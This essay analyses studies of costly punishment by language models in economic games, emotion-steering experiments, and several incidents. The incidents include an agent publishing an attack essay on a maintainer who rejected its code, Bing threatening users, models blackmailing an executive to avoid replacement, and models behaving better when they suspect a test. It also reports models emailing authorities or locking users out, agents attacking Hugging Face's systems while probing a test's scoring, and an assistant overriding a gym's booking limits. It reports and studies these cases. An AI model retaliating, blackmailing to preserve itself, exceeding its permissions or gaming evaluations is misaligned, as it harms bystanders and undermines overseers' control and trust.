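|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 13 and 4 | 98 and 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 and 74 | 100 and 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 90 and 79 | 95 and 100 |

The abstract that Li and Shirado published with the conference version says that reasoning models consistently reduce norm enforcement. Their results as victims support this, but their results as onlookers vary by company. DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more than its ordinary one, and so did Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it used extended thinking. In the ultimatum game, DeepSeek's reasoning model also held out for a larger share, about 22% of the money compared with 10%. (Even that is less than people usually demand.)

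A selfish player wouldn't pay to punish in a single round, so the drop in punishment from GPT-4o to o1 is what you would expect if reasoning makes a model act more selfishly. The drop also fits the results on cooperation, which fell in every model family. Making GPT-4o work through 15 steps before it answered cut its cooperation in a public goods game from 96% to 33%. But o1 wasn't purely selfish, since it still paid to punish in 59 of 100 trials as an onlooker.

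GPT-4o, unusually, punished 13 times out of 100 when it was the victim and 98 times out of 100 when somebody else was. Chimpanzees punish more when they are the victims, and an agent driven by something like anger at its own losses presumably would too. It seems more likely that GPT-4o had learned from human writing that people ought to stand up for others, and perhaps that an assistant shouldn't make a fuss on its own behalf. It would then be imitating what people approve of, which can differ from what they do.

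The same model also had a punishment ratio of zero in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. It could reward contributors in that game, whereas Li and Shirado's onlooker could only punish or do nothing. Human onlookers also punish less when they can help the victim instead, so a near-universal readiness to punish may reflect the available options more than the model's disposition.

### Punishing the wrong players

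Punishment can deter free-riding only if it falls on free-riders. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, examines whom models punish. It covers only one model family, Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game, in which an agent could again spend one token to impose a penalty of three on another.

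In comparable experiments with people, the option to punish raised contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens out of 20. In the Qwen models, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size.

The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters punished the most generous players. For both, each extra token an agent contributed in the first round was associated with more than one extra unit of punishment for that agent. The largest model slightly favoured punishing low contributors, as people usually do. The 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors in the first round but high contributors over the whole game. Teo considers these results unstable and says they need to be replicated.

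People sometimes punish generous players too, and one explanation is that punished free-riders want revenge. Revenge can't explain what happened in the first round, because nobody had been punished yet. Teo also found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next, and took this as a sign that the models didn't retaliate. But the prompt that Teo prints for the punishing stage lists only what the others contributed, so the agents may not have known they had been punished. The software also counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish, so the models may have punished more than the figures show.

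*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), a broader study, also found no benefit from punishment. It tested twelve models, each small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, in a similar game. Of the nine models that could be compared, four contributed less in the last round when punishment was available than when it wasn't, by as much as 53% of what they had to give. Most models punished in nearly every run. Those that spent the most on punishment tended to have the largest drops in contributions, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished and their contributions didn't change.

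This punishment looks like neither deterrence nor imitation of people. A punisher trying to deter would have tried something else when contributions fell, and a group that behaved like people would have responded to penalties by contributing more. The models were evidently able to use the option to pay for punishment, but they didn't use it to achieve anything. Whether larger models would do the same is an open question, since neither Teo nor Bin Tareaf tested any.

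### Wording, memory and worthless tokens

These percentages shift with some changes that ought to make no difference, so they don't measure how punitive a model is.

Teo called the same penalty "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or "points". In the last round, the 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens on average under "punishment" and 5.9 under "points", although the payoffs were identical. The harsher words didn't have a consistent effect across model sizes, so the models weren't simply reacting to an emotional term. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two options in a prisoner's dilemma prompt, Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points. Researchers using slightly different prompts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how cooperative the same model is.

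People also respond to wording, and some changes in wording carry information. If a prompt tells an agent that it is self-interested, we should expect it to behave selfishly. But if a result shifts after a change that carries no information, such as reordering a list, it isn't good evidence of a settled preference for punishing.

A second difficulty is that the models were probably trained on descriptions of these games. Many textbooks describe the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game and how people play them. Bin Tareaf tested for this by changing the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. A responder trying to maximize points should then reject every offer below 40 and accept every offer above it.

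Only one of the twelve models, the only one trained to reason, rejected offers exactly when doing so would earn it more points. Qwen3-32B instead rejected only offers of 30 and below, which is about where people start rejecting in the ordinary game, and accepted 33 and 37 even though rejecting them would have earned it more. It is the clearest case of imitation in these experiments because it applied the human rule in a game where that rule lost it points. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points.

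The same model also behaved as if it had memorized that players are expected to defect at the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was better in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of final rounds.

In the ordinary ultimatum game, Gemma-2 and an older Qwen model rejected nearly every offer, though the offers ran up to half the money. They were probably not responding to the offers at all, so a high average rejection rate is not enough to show that a model is punishing unfairness.

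The last problem is that the tokens have no value outside the game. A person who pays a dollar to punish a cheater goes home with a dollar less, but a model has a reason to save tokens only if it treats the score as a goal. The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* had no stated goal, and they received a separate budget for sanctions in every round, which may have suggested that they were supposed to spend it. These experiments show that models will choose an option described as costly punishment, but they can't measure how much a model would give up to punish someone, which is what the human experiments were designed to do.

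A better test of deterrence would keep the wording fixed and vary only whether the offender will play again and whether anyone else can see the penalty. A model that punishes to deter should punish much less when neither is true, while one that imitates people would probably keep punishing.

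## Whether emotion-like states drive punishment in language models

A language model that learned to punish from human writing may also have learned something like anger, because predicting what people write requires predicting what angry people do next. Researchers have asked models how they feel before giving them the chance to punish, told models that they are angry, and altered the numbers inside them. The results are fairly good evidence that talk of emotion, and internal patterns linked to emotion, can change what a model does, but they don't yet show that models punish because of an emotion-like state.

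### A punishment game with questions about feelings

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 adults in a third-party punishment game. The agents were 1,017 copies each of GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each copy had a profile with one human participant's age, gender and scores on five questionnaires.

In every round, two players had earned 30 points together, and the first player divided them either equally or in their own favour, from 16:14 up to 20:10. An onlooker with 10 points could accept the split or give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the first player's points to zero. The second player got nothing extra either way. Each onlooker played 60 rounds, one for each combination of the six splits and ten amounts, and met a new pair of players each time, so punishing couldn't earn them better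 treatment later.

Before and after choosing, the onlooker rated their emotion from −100 to +100 on valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how calm or excited they are). The scales don't name any emotion, so an unpleasant, excited state could be anger, disgust or fear.

The models punished much more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. For example, if a person punished in 30% of cases, odds 12 times as high would mean punishing in about 84%.

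People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models accepted equal splits, but their punishment jumped at 16:14 and then stayed about the same up to 20:10. They were therefore willing to destroy 16 points because someone had taken one point more than half. The models also responded less to the cost than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing was more expensive. (People didn't have much at stake either, since each point was worth 0.01 yuan. The models had nothing at stake.)

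All four models reported more negative emotion than people did after an unfair split. Among the unfair splits, lower valence (more negative emotion) went with more punishment, even after adjusting for cost. The correlation was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.19 for people. Liu and colleagues also trained a program to predict each decision from the split, the cost and the first pair of ratings. Valence was the most useful predictor for both reasoning models, while for people it was the unfairness of the split, followed by the cost. As punishing became more expensive, emotion played a smaller part in people's decisions and a larger part in the reasoning models'.

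One would expect these results if emotion drove the models' decisions, but also if the models had learned that unfair splits are bad, that bad things deserve a low rating, and that people who do bad things deserve a penalty. In the second case, the rating and the penalty would occur together without either causing the other.

The profiles are a further complication because two of the questionnaires measured how strongly a person reacts to witnessing injustice and how emotionally reactive they are in general. Including those scores in a model's instructions could lead it to write about feelings for reasons unrelated to the split. When Liu and colleagues removed the profiles, the agents' emotions and choices were less like people's.

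### What changed when nobody asked

To find out whether emotion causes the punishment, Liu and colleagues ran the game again without the questions about emotion, and the models punished less. The table shows how closely each group's valence ratings tracked its punishment, and roughly how much the odds of punishing rose when the questions were included. The last column is calculated from the paper's regression results.

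| Group | Correlation of valence with punishment | Odds of punishing when asked about emotion, compared with not asked |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | 2 times |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 2 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 11 times |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 170 times |

Being interrupted by a question might itself change behaviour, so the researchers had 66 people do simple sums instead of reporting their emotions, marking the answers on the same kind of grid. The sums made no reliable difference to how often they punished, while 76 other people punished more once they had to report their emotions. The published results of this control cover only people, so we don't know how sums would have affected the models.

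Liu and colleagues take the experiment as the first causal evidence that language models turn emotion into action. They also say it rules out the possibility that the models merely learned the link between emotion and punishment from their training text. I don't think it does. The experiment shows that asking models about emotion makes them punish more, but there is a simpler explanation for this effect.

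A language model generates each part of its answer from the text so far, including what it has already written. After rating its feeling about a split at −70, it may punish simply because that is consistent with the rating. In human writing, people who are that upset seldom let the matter go. Asking the model how it feels about a split could also work as a hint that there may be something to feel bad about.

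The table gives this explanation some support. Among the four models, the more closely a model's emotion ratings were tied to its choices, the less the question affected it. We would expect the opposite if the question worked by bringing out an emotion that was already guiding the model. GPT-3.5 was affected most, yet its ratings barely predicted when it would punish, and it reported negative emotion even after equal splits. This is only four models, and the correlations are hard to compare, because a model that punishes nearly every unfair split leaves little variation for its ratings to predict. Still, the pattern counts somewhat against the idea that the question reveals an existing emotion.

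Repeating the sums with models would help only a little. It would show whether any interruption has the same effect, but not whether the models were responding to an internal state or to their own words. A better test would change the rating after the model has written it, say from −70 to +10, and then let the model choose. If punishment fell, the written number would be at least part of the cause. Fish and colleagues used a similar method on pricing agents, and found that replacing the agents' written plans changed their prices. Another useful comparison would be to ask the models to rate the fairness of the split instead of their feelings, which would draw attention to the offence without mentioning emotion.

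Even if the simpler explanation is right, the effect could matter in practice. Many AI agents keep notes and reread them. If an agent writes that a supplier's conduct was infuriating, rereading that note could lead it to single out a culprit and push it towards retaliation for weeks, which is much of what anger does for a person.

### Why the same models hardly punish elsewhere

DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair splits readily in this game, and it nearly always punished as an onlooker in Li and Shirado's experiment. But it hardly punished at all in the public goods game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. The teams may have used different versions of the model, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

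The questions about emotion don't explain it either, since Li and Shirado didn't ask their models about feelings and still got very high rates of punishment. The number of points removed for each point spent on punishing also doesn't explain much. It was about 4 on average when an onlooker punished an unfair split in the game with 30 points, 5 in Li and Shirado's experiment, and 3 in the public goods game.

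A model that punished to deter should have punished more in the public goods game, because the game had 15 rounds and the other players could still change their behaviour. Instead, the models punished less there. Li and Shirado's prompts left some room for deterrence, since they described future interaction as "uncertain" and didn't rule out the players meeting again. *Outraged AI* left less room, because each round had new players.

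The most important difference is probably that the public goods game had few offenders. In the other two experiments, the researchers built the offence into the design. In one, 50 of the 60 rounds had an unfair split, and in the other, by Li and Shirado, every punishment trial began with a player who had already taken points or refused to give any. In the public goods game, the offence had to come from other copies of the same model, and none of the DeepSeek-V3 agents counted as a free-rider.

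The experiments also offered different choices. An agent in the public goods game could reward contributors to support cooperation, while the onlookers in the other two experiments could only punish by a fixed amount or do nothing.

The all-or-nothing penalty doesn't explain the jump at 16:14. It can make a mild objection look severe, because an onlooker who would have taken 2 points from the first player has to take 16 or none. But people faced the same penalty and punished small offences less often than large ones. The models seem to have applied something closer to a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment.

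GPT-4o is harder to explain, because it punished far more often as an onlooker than as the victim. It may have been distinguishing theft from stinginess rather than standing up for others. In Li and Shirado's prompts, the onlooker saw one player take points from another, while the victim's partner had only failed to give any. That distinction would also fit the public goods game, where a player can be stingy but can't steal, and where GPT-4o didn't punish at all.

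None of these experiments changed one feature at a time, so the explanation remains a guess. Researchers could easily test it by starting with the 30-point game and separately adding a smaller penalty, a way to compensate the victim, or later rounds with the same players, to see which reduces punishment.

### Telling a model that it is angry

A more direct approach is to assign the model an emotion in the prompt. Liu and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models behaved differently after a prompt such as "you are angry". They point out that we can't learn from such prompts whether a model has emotion-like states of its own that guide its choices.

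A model that punishes more after a prompt describes it as angry has shown that it has learned how angry people behave and will act that way on cue, much as an actor can play a furious man without having been angry beforehand. Imitating human anger requires that knowledge, but we can't tell from the model's response to such a prompt whether it would use the knowledge when nobody mentions anger.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used the ultimatum game to test whether models respond to emotions as people do. The researchers induced sadness or disgust, then offered the models unfair splits in neutral wording. Most models rejected more offers than they did in a neutral state, as experiments on people have also found. This happened without induced anger, so a model doesn't need anger in particular to punish more. But the paper notes that the ultimatum game is widely studied and that its emotional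 effects are probably well represented in the models' training data. The models could therefore have learned the finding from sources such as psychology textbooks.

### Turning up anger inside a model

Researchers can instead change the model's internal activity, without telling it anything. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. If certain combinations of these numbers go with anger, a researcher can look for them and then strengthen them, a technique called activation steering.

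Suppose, for simplicity, that a model's activations are just two numbers, which average (3, 1) for texts about anger and (1, 1) for texts about other emotions. The direction for anger is the difference, (2, 0). If the model's current state is (0, 4), adding half of this direction changes it to (1, 4), and adding twice the direction changes it to (4, 4). The model then continues from the altered state, with the same prompt. Subtracting the direction weakens anger instead.

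In general, steering replaces the activations h with

h + αs,

where s is the direction and α is how strongly the researcher applies it.

In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) studied 23 small models, each with no more than 4 billion parameters. For each model, they built directions for anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise from short descriptions of events that had caused those emotions in people. They added these directions in the middle third of the model's layers, then had it make choices in several economic games.

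Steering the models towards emotions changed many of their choices, but so did steering them in random directions. In one of the Llama models, for example, emotion steering moved the average choice by 39% of the possible range, and random steering moved it by 40%. The other models showed the same pattern. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the model, regardless of what the added direction represented.

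Steering towards emotions moved choices slightly in the direction that experiments on people would predict, by at most about 7% of the range when averaged over the games. Random steering produced almost no net movement in that direction. The effect of emotions was strongest for responders in the ultimatum game, where it reached 32% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model but was close to zero in the Gemma models. These figures combine all six emotions, so they don't show how much anger contributed.

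Lin and colleagues also checked whether steering a model towards an emotion made it name that emotion when asked how it felt. They steered one layer at a time across the Qwen2.5 models, 88 layers in total. Even at the highest strength, steering towards anger made "anger" the favoured answer in only 29 layers. If the directions often fail to produce that answer, they may not be very good at producing whatever would make a model act angry.

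In 18 of the 23 models, steering changed choices more when the model reasoned before answering. Lin and colleagues suggest that a slight early bias has more chances to build up over a long chain of reasoning. In people, by contrast, better self-control was associated with accepting unfair offers more often.

### Anger, blackmail and lost leverage

The most detailed work on emotion inside a large model is Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which reports experiments on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers asked the model to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back into it, and recorded the pattern of activations characteristic of each emotion.

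These patterns respond to the situation a message describes, not just to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the dose rose to dangerous levels, with the rest of the message unchanged. The pattern for "angry" activated when a user asked for help getting young people on low incomes to spend more. Nobody had wronged the model, so this looks more like indignation than resentment, though the example involves no punishment.

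To test whether the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers used a fictional scenario in which the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 responded with blackmail in 22% of runs, though the released version rarely does so. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it less common. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report blackmail rates of 72% when the researchers turned desperation up and calm down, and 0% when they did the reverse.

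A moderate increase in anger led to more blackmail, but a large increase led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company. That destroyed its leverage, so in this sense strong anger made the model less strategic.

In the theories of Schelling and Frank, anger is useful because it makes a threat believable, but the angry agent still has to make the threat and give the other side time to respond. The strongly steered model revealed the affair without doing either. This hurt the executive and gained the model nothing, so it resembles costly punishment by an agent with a retributive preference more than it resembles a commitment device.

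This comparison deserves little weight, however, because very strong steering can make a model behave strangely in general. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered a model towards and away from altruism and found that this changed both what it wrote and how much money it gave away. At high strengths, the model's stated reasons sometimes didn't match its final choice, its language became grandiose, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. A model in that condition might reveal a secret because it had lost track of its plan. Anthropic doesn't report how often strong steering towards anger led the model to reveal the secret, or whether equally strong steering in a random direction had the same effect.

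*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a LessWrong post, tested steering on the same blackmail scenario. Strong steering towards calm eliminated blackmail and left most of the model's output coherent, while equally strong steering in random directions made the output incoherent. This suggests that steering towards calm has an effect beyond disrupting the model. Its author was about 80% confident that the effect was real but only about 50% confident of the interpretation, and reports three cases in which a control showed that a promising number meant nothing.

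Anthropic's researchers also found that strengthening desperation made the model cheat more on programming tasks it couldn't complete honestly, sometimes while its written reasoning looked calm and methodical. This matters for studies like *Outraged AI* because a model that writes calmly may still have an emotion-like state that affects what it does. The high punishment rates in Li and Shirado's experiment show that models will punish without being asked about emotion, but they don't rule out the involvement of such a state.

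### How to tell what the emotion is doing

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think these patterns fall short of functional emotions. They accept that an emotion needs neither a body nor a conscious feeling, but they think it has to interpret a situation in a way that depends on context and then reorganise how the whole system works. When a person is frightened, for example, their attention narrows, their decisions speed up, and the change lasts for a while. Goldenberg and Gross see partial evidence of context-dependent interpretation in Claude and no real evidence of reorganisation. On their account, the model has learned to represent the concept of anger, and this representation influences the next words as any other feature of the context would.

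Part of this objection depends on what researchers have measured. In current language models, how much weight each piece of text gets depends on the activations, so strengthening anger could narrow a model's attention to the offence. An experiment could test this. The point about duration is stronger. Anthropic reports that the emotion patterns are mostly local, meaning they follow the emotion relevant to the text at that moment and don't track Claude's own state over time. Such a pattern couldn't sustain a grudge by itself, though the offence would still be in the conversation and could activate the pattern again.

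A state may help predict punishment even if it doesn't meet Goldenberg and Gross's standard. An internal pattern that registers an offence and makes retaliation more likely would matter to the offender whether or not psychologists would call it an emotion. We need to know whether models that punish have such a pattern, and whether their punishing depends on it.

A good test would identify the anger direction using texts that have nothing to do with economic games or punishment. The model would then play the 30-point game without being asked about feelings. If emotion drives punishment, the anger direction should become active when the model reads about an unfair split, before it has chosen. Strengthening the direction should increase punishment, and weakening it should reduce punishment. Adding a random direction of the same strength should not change how much the model punishes.

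The extra punishment should also fall on the wrongdoer. If strengthening anger made the model just as willing to take points from the innocent second player, it would have produced general hostility, or perhaps confusion, rather than a response to wrongdoing. Sadness and disgust would be worth testing in the same way, given their effects in the ultimatum game. Liu and colleagues recommend looking inside the models next. None of the experiments described here has combined these steps to study punishment.

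To show that a model doesn't need anger to punish, researchers would need the opposite result. They would suppress the anger pattern, check that the model could still reason properly, and then put it in the position of the seller with two cheating customers, only one of whom plans to stay in business. If the model still penalised that customer but filled the other's last order, it would be punishing for the expected effects and not out of anger. If it let both of them off, its punishment would seem to depend on anger as well as planning. Neither result would show whether the model feels anything.

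## Apparent retaliation by deployed and tested AI agents

In February 2026, an AI agent published an essay attacking a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Many people described this as revenge. The agent tried to harm him because of something he had done, which is enough for punishment in the broad sense. It is harder to say why it did so, because this was not an experiment and most of the useful records are missing. Laboratory tests of blackmail and whistleblowing by AI models have better records, but those behaviors differ slightly from punishment.

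### The rejected code

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. As Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he and his colleagues were struggling to handle a large volume of poor code written by AI. They had started to require that a human who understood the changes take responsibility for any new code.

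The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on a computer and online with little supervision. It proposed replacing one way of combining arrays of numbers with a faster one, which by its own measurement cut the time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the request on 11 February, according to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), a comparison of open-source projects' policies on AI.

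The speed of the code had little to do with its rejection. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and kept it as an exercise for beginners. In a second post, he explains that writing up the task took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile and depended too much on the computer running the code, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anyone.

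The agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions, found that he had made similar improvements, and wrote an essay of about 1,100 words calling him a prejudiced hypocrite. It speculated that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom", and presented some invented details as fact. It also searched the internet for personal information about him. It published the essay on its blog and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. SoylentNews' *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request*, a repost of a press report, quotes the comment: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting Matplotlib."

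A second post under the agent's name, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), described the affair as a battle. It put the essay under the heading "Counterattack" and included "Fight back" among the lessons learned. The next steps it listed were to see whether Shambaugh responded, perhaps appeal to the other maintainers, keep contributing code, and document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

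Shambaugh replied that a public accusation of prejudice was a wholly inappropriate response to a closed request, but that he would extend the agent some grace. The agent apologised in the thread and in another blog post, and kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly from people who had followed a link to its essay without reading the original thread. He thought his own account had contained the damage, at least for now.

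### The operator and the personality file

The person running the agent came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. Shambaugh published the operator's account in a post, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has a copy. The operator called the project a social experiment. The agent was meant to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog frequently about its work so the operator could follow along. When the agent mentioned a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

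The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the essay before it appeared. One of the denials lacks a "not", so it reads as an admission that the operator told the agent what to say, but this is probably a slip because it comes between two other denials. After the agent reported that people were criticising it, the operator told it to "act more professional", but left it running for six days after the essay appeared and never explained why.

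OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the software automatically inserts this file into the model's prompt at the start of every turn. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" with strong opinions and included the instruction "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you."

The file contained no instruction to harm anyone, and the rule described there as the only real one began "Don't be an asshole." But the agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line "Don't stand down" was added. The operator might have written it, or the agent might have added it after spending time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

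### Revenge, pressure, imitation or instruction

The simplest explanation is that a human ordered the attack. Shambaugh gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. That leaves a 75% chance that an agent acted without instructions or approval.

His best evidence is the timing. In a third post, also in the AI Incident Database, he reports that the essay appeared about 8 hours into a 59-hour period when the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, which is not how any person works. But a single message from the operator could have prompted the essay without appearing in this record. The operator is also anonymous and had an obvious reason to play down their part.

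Even if the operator did not order the post, human instructions mattered. An agent told to blog often about its work was likely to write about having its code rejected, and one told to push back was likely to complain. It is still unclear why the agent attacked Shambaugh personally instead of only defending the code.

Imitation explains this rather well. People whose work has been rejected have written many angry posts online, and they often go through their opponent's history, accuse them of hypocrisy and appeal to onlookers for support. A language model will have learned from many such posts. The guesses about Shambaugh's insecurity were no evidence that the code was good, but they are typical of the genre, as is the apology once other people object.

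Shambaugh accepts that such agents may only be playing characters, but thinks this doesn't matter. If a man breaks into your house, he writes, it doesn't matter whether the man is a career criminal or just trying out the lifestyle. This is true for the victim, but the distinction matters a good deal for predicting what agents will do. An agent that is playing a part would probably punish where its character would, even if this achieves nothing, and a different personality file might stop it.

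Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. The link it left on the closed request and the demand to judge the code on its merits both support this. If he is right, the essay was instrumental punishment, meant to change what he or other maintainers did next. But it was a clumsy way to apply pressure, because the agent did the harm first and never offered to undo it. A credible threat works because the other side can still avoid the harm by giving in.

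Accounts conflict on whether the agent withdrew the essay when it apologised. According to the press report, the essay was removed, but Shambaugh later wrote that it had stayed up.

The agent may also have wanted revenge. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* calls the essay "retribution", and the agent's own talk of a counterattack also suggests this motive. But an agent imitating an angry programmer would use the same words. An agent that wanted retribution should also have wanted to keep hurting Shambaugh, or at least been reluctant to make peace. This one apologised within days, and Shambaugh knows of no other attacks by it.

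Something like anger might still have influenced the model as it wrote. Anthropic's researchers have changed a model's behaviour by amplifying anger inside it, but nobody recorded this model's internal activity. The operator switched between models from several companies, so it isn't clear which one wrote the essay.

Most likely, a model with a combative personality file and a standing instruction to blog had its code rejected and responded as people do in online quarrels. It may also have been trying to get the code accepted. The record can be explained without a wish to see Shambaugh suffer, but it doesn't rule one out.

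### Bing's empty threats

Three years earlier, in February 2023, Microsoft gave some users early access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot made more lurid threats but could not carry them out. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, had published some of the chatbot's confidential instructions. When he asked what it thought of him, it found reports of this online and called him a threat to its security and privacy. In another exchange, it told him that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack, expose and ruin him, and then deleted the message.

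The remark to von Hagen has the form of a deterrent threat, with a condition and a penalty. But the chatbot could only search the web and reply to the user, so it couldn't send an email, publish a post or break into a computer. It also kept no memory from one conversation to the next. About the worst it could do to a user was end the conversation. Microsoft soon limited the length of chats because long ones seemed to lead to this behaviour.

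Bing's threats therefore show that a language model can write threats of retaliation without being asked to, but not whether Bing would have retaliated if it had the means. Rathbun had a blog, an account on a code-sharing site, and permission to use both without asking. The two systems may have acted differently more because of that access than because one was more vengeful.

### Blackmail before the fact

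Anthropic tested models in a fictional scenario in which an email assistant faces replacement and learns of an executive's affair. The assistant therefore has a reason to threaten someone and a way to do it. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail, and a month later it published results for 16 models from several developers. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

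The threat was meant to stop the replacement. A model would typically tell the executive that his affair would stay secret if he called off the replacement. This is coercion rather than punishment, because it tries to change what someone will do instead of responding to what they have done. The models didn't resort to blackmail in a control version with no threatened replacement and no conflict between their goals and the company's, so they don't seem to have been punishing the executive for the affair.

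Anthropic measured whether the models made the threat, but didn't test what they would do if the executive refused and the replacement went ahead. That would be the relevant test of punishment, because a model that cares only about its own survival has nothing to gain by exposing the affair once the decision is final, just as the chain store has nothing to gain by fighting in the last town. If the model exposed the affair anyway, it would be acting like an agent that had either a retributive preference or committed itself to carrying out its threats.

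A test could tell the model that the replacement was irreversible and leave it with email access for a short time. The closest experiment so far is a later one by Anthropic, in which strongly amplifying a pattern for anger led a model to reveal the affair to the whole company. But the replacement hadn't happened yet in that experiment either, and the researchers had tampered with the model.

The percentages are weak evidence of how often deployed models would blackmail people. Anthropic deliberately closed off gentler options, and Shambaugh notes that the company called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. The models may also have detected that the scenarios were contrived. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

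Newer models have done better, and the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely resorts to blackmail. This may be because of better training, but it may also be because the scenario was famous by then. A model that recognises a test can behave well in it without having changed much otherwise.

### Reporting a user's fraud

In another of Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 faced no threat to itself. It was working for a fictional drug company and found evidence that the company was falsifying clinical trial results. Its instructions encouraged it to act boldly, and it emailed the authorities to report the fraud. In other tests of this kind, it locked users out of systems or contacted journalists.

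This is closer to third-party punishment than anything in the blackmail tests. The model was an onlooker unharmed by the fraud, which had already begun, and its report would probably lead to penalties for the people responsible. But a report of this kind also protects patients from a dangerous drug, so the model could have sent the same email whether it aimed to protect them or to punish the fraudsters. Only the first aim would be satisfied if the regulator corrected the data and penalized no one. Locking someone out of a computer is a clearer case of incapacitation, since it stops the wrongdoing directly.

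Protective and retributive aims would lead a model to act differently when the harm is already over. If the fraud ended ten years ago, the drug is off the market and those responsible have retired, a protective model has little reason to report them except to deter others, while a retributive model has as much reason as ever. Tests could easily vary whether the harm is ongoing, and the results would show more about punishment than another count of how often models contact regulators.

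Later results suggest that the models weren't always responding to harm. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test others in simulated situations, and tried it on 14 leading models. Some reported companies for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that familiar story patterns might influence the models more than any consistent drive to reduce harm. In many such stories, an employee discovers that a company is secretly dumping something and reports it.

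The reports also depended on how much freedom the instructions gave the model and whether the company's leaders were involved in the supposed wrongdoing. So how readily a model acts against a wrongdoer may depend heavily on its assigned role, as it probably did for Rathbun.

### Harm without an offence, and the missing records

Agents can do serious damage without punishing anyone. Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test they were taking was scored.

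Tuquero also describes a man who asked his AI assistant to book him a gym class. The assistant booked him into classes several weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow, and removed another customer from a waiting list. That customer had done nothing to provoke it and was simply in the way, though they might well have taken it personally. The harm was indifferent, like that done by a seller who drops one buyer to make room for a bigger one.

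Unless a human was behind it, the Matplotlib case shows that a deployed agent can produce behaviour that looks like retaliation, but not how often this happens. Agents have had a lot of code rejected since OpenClaw appeared, and those that accept rejection don't make the news. One attack per hundred rejections would be alarming, but one per ten million would be of little concern. Matias (2026), a researcher who expects harassment by AI agents to become more common, asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples. A collection would help, but estimating a rate would also require counting the rejections that led to no attack.

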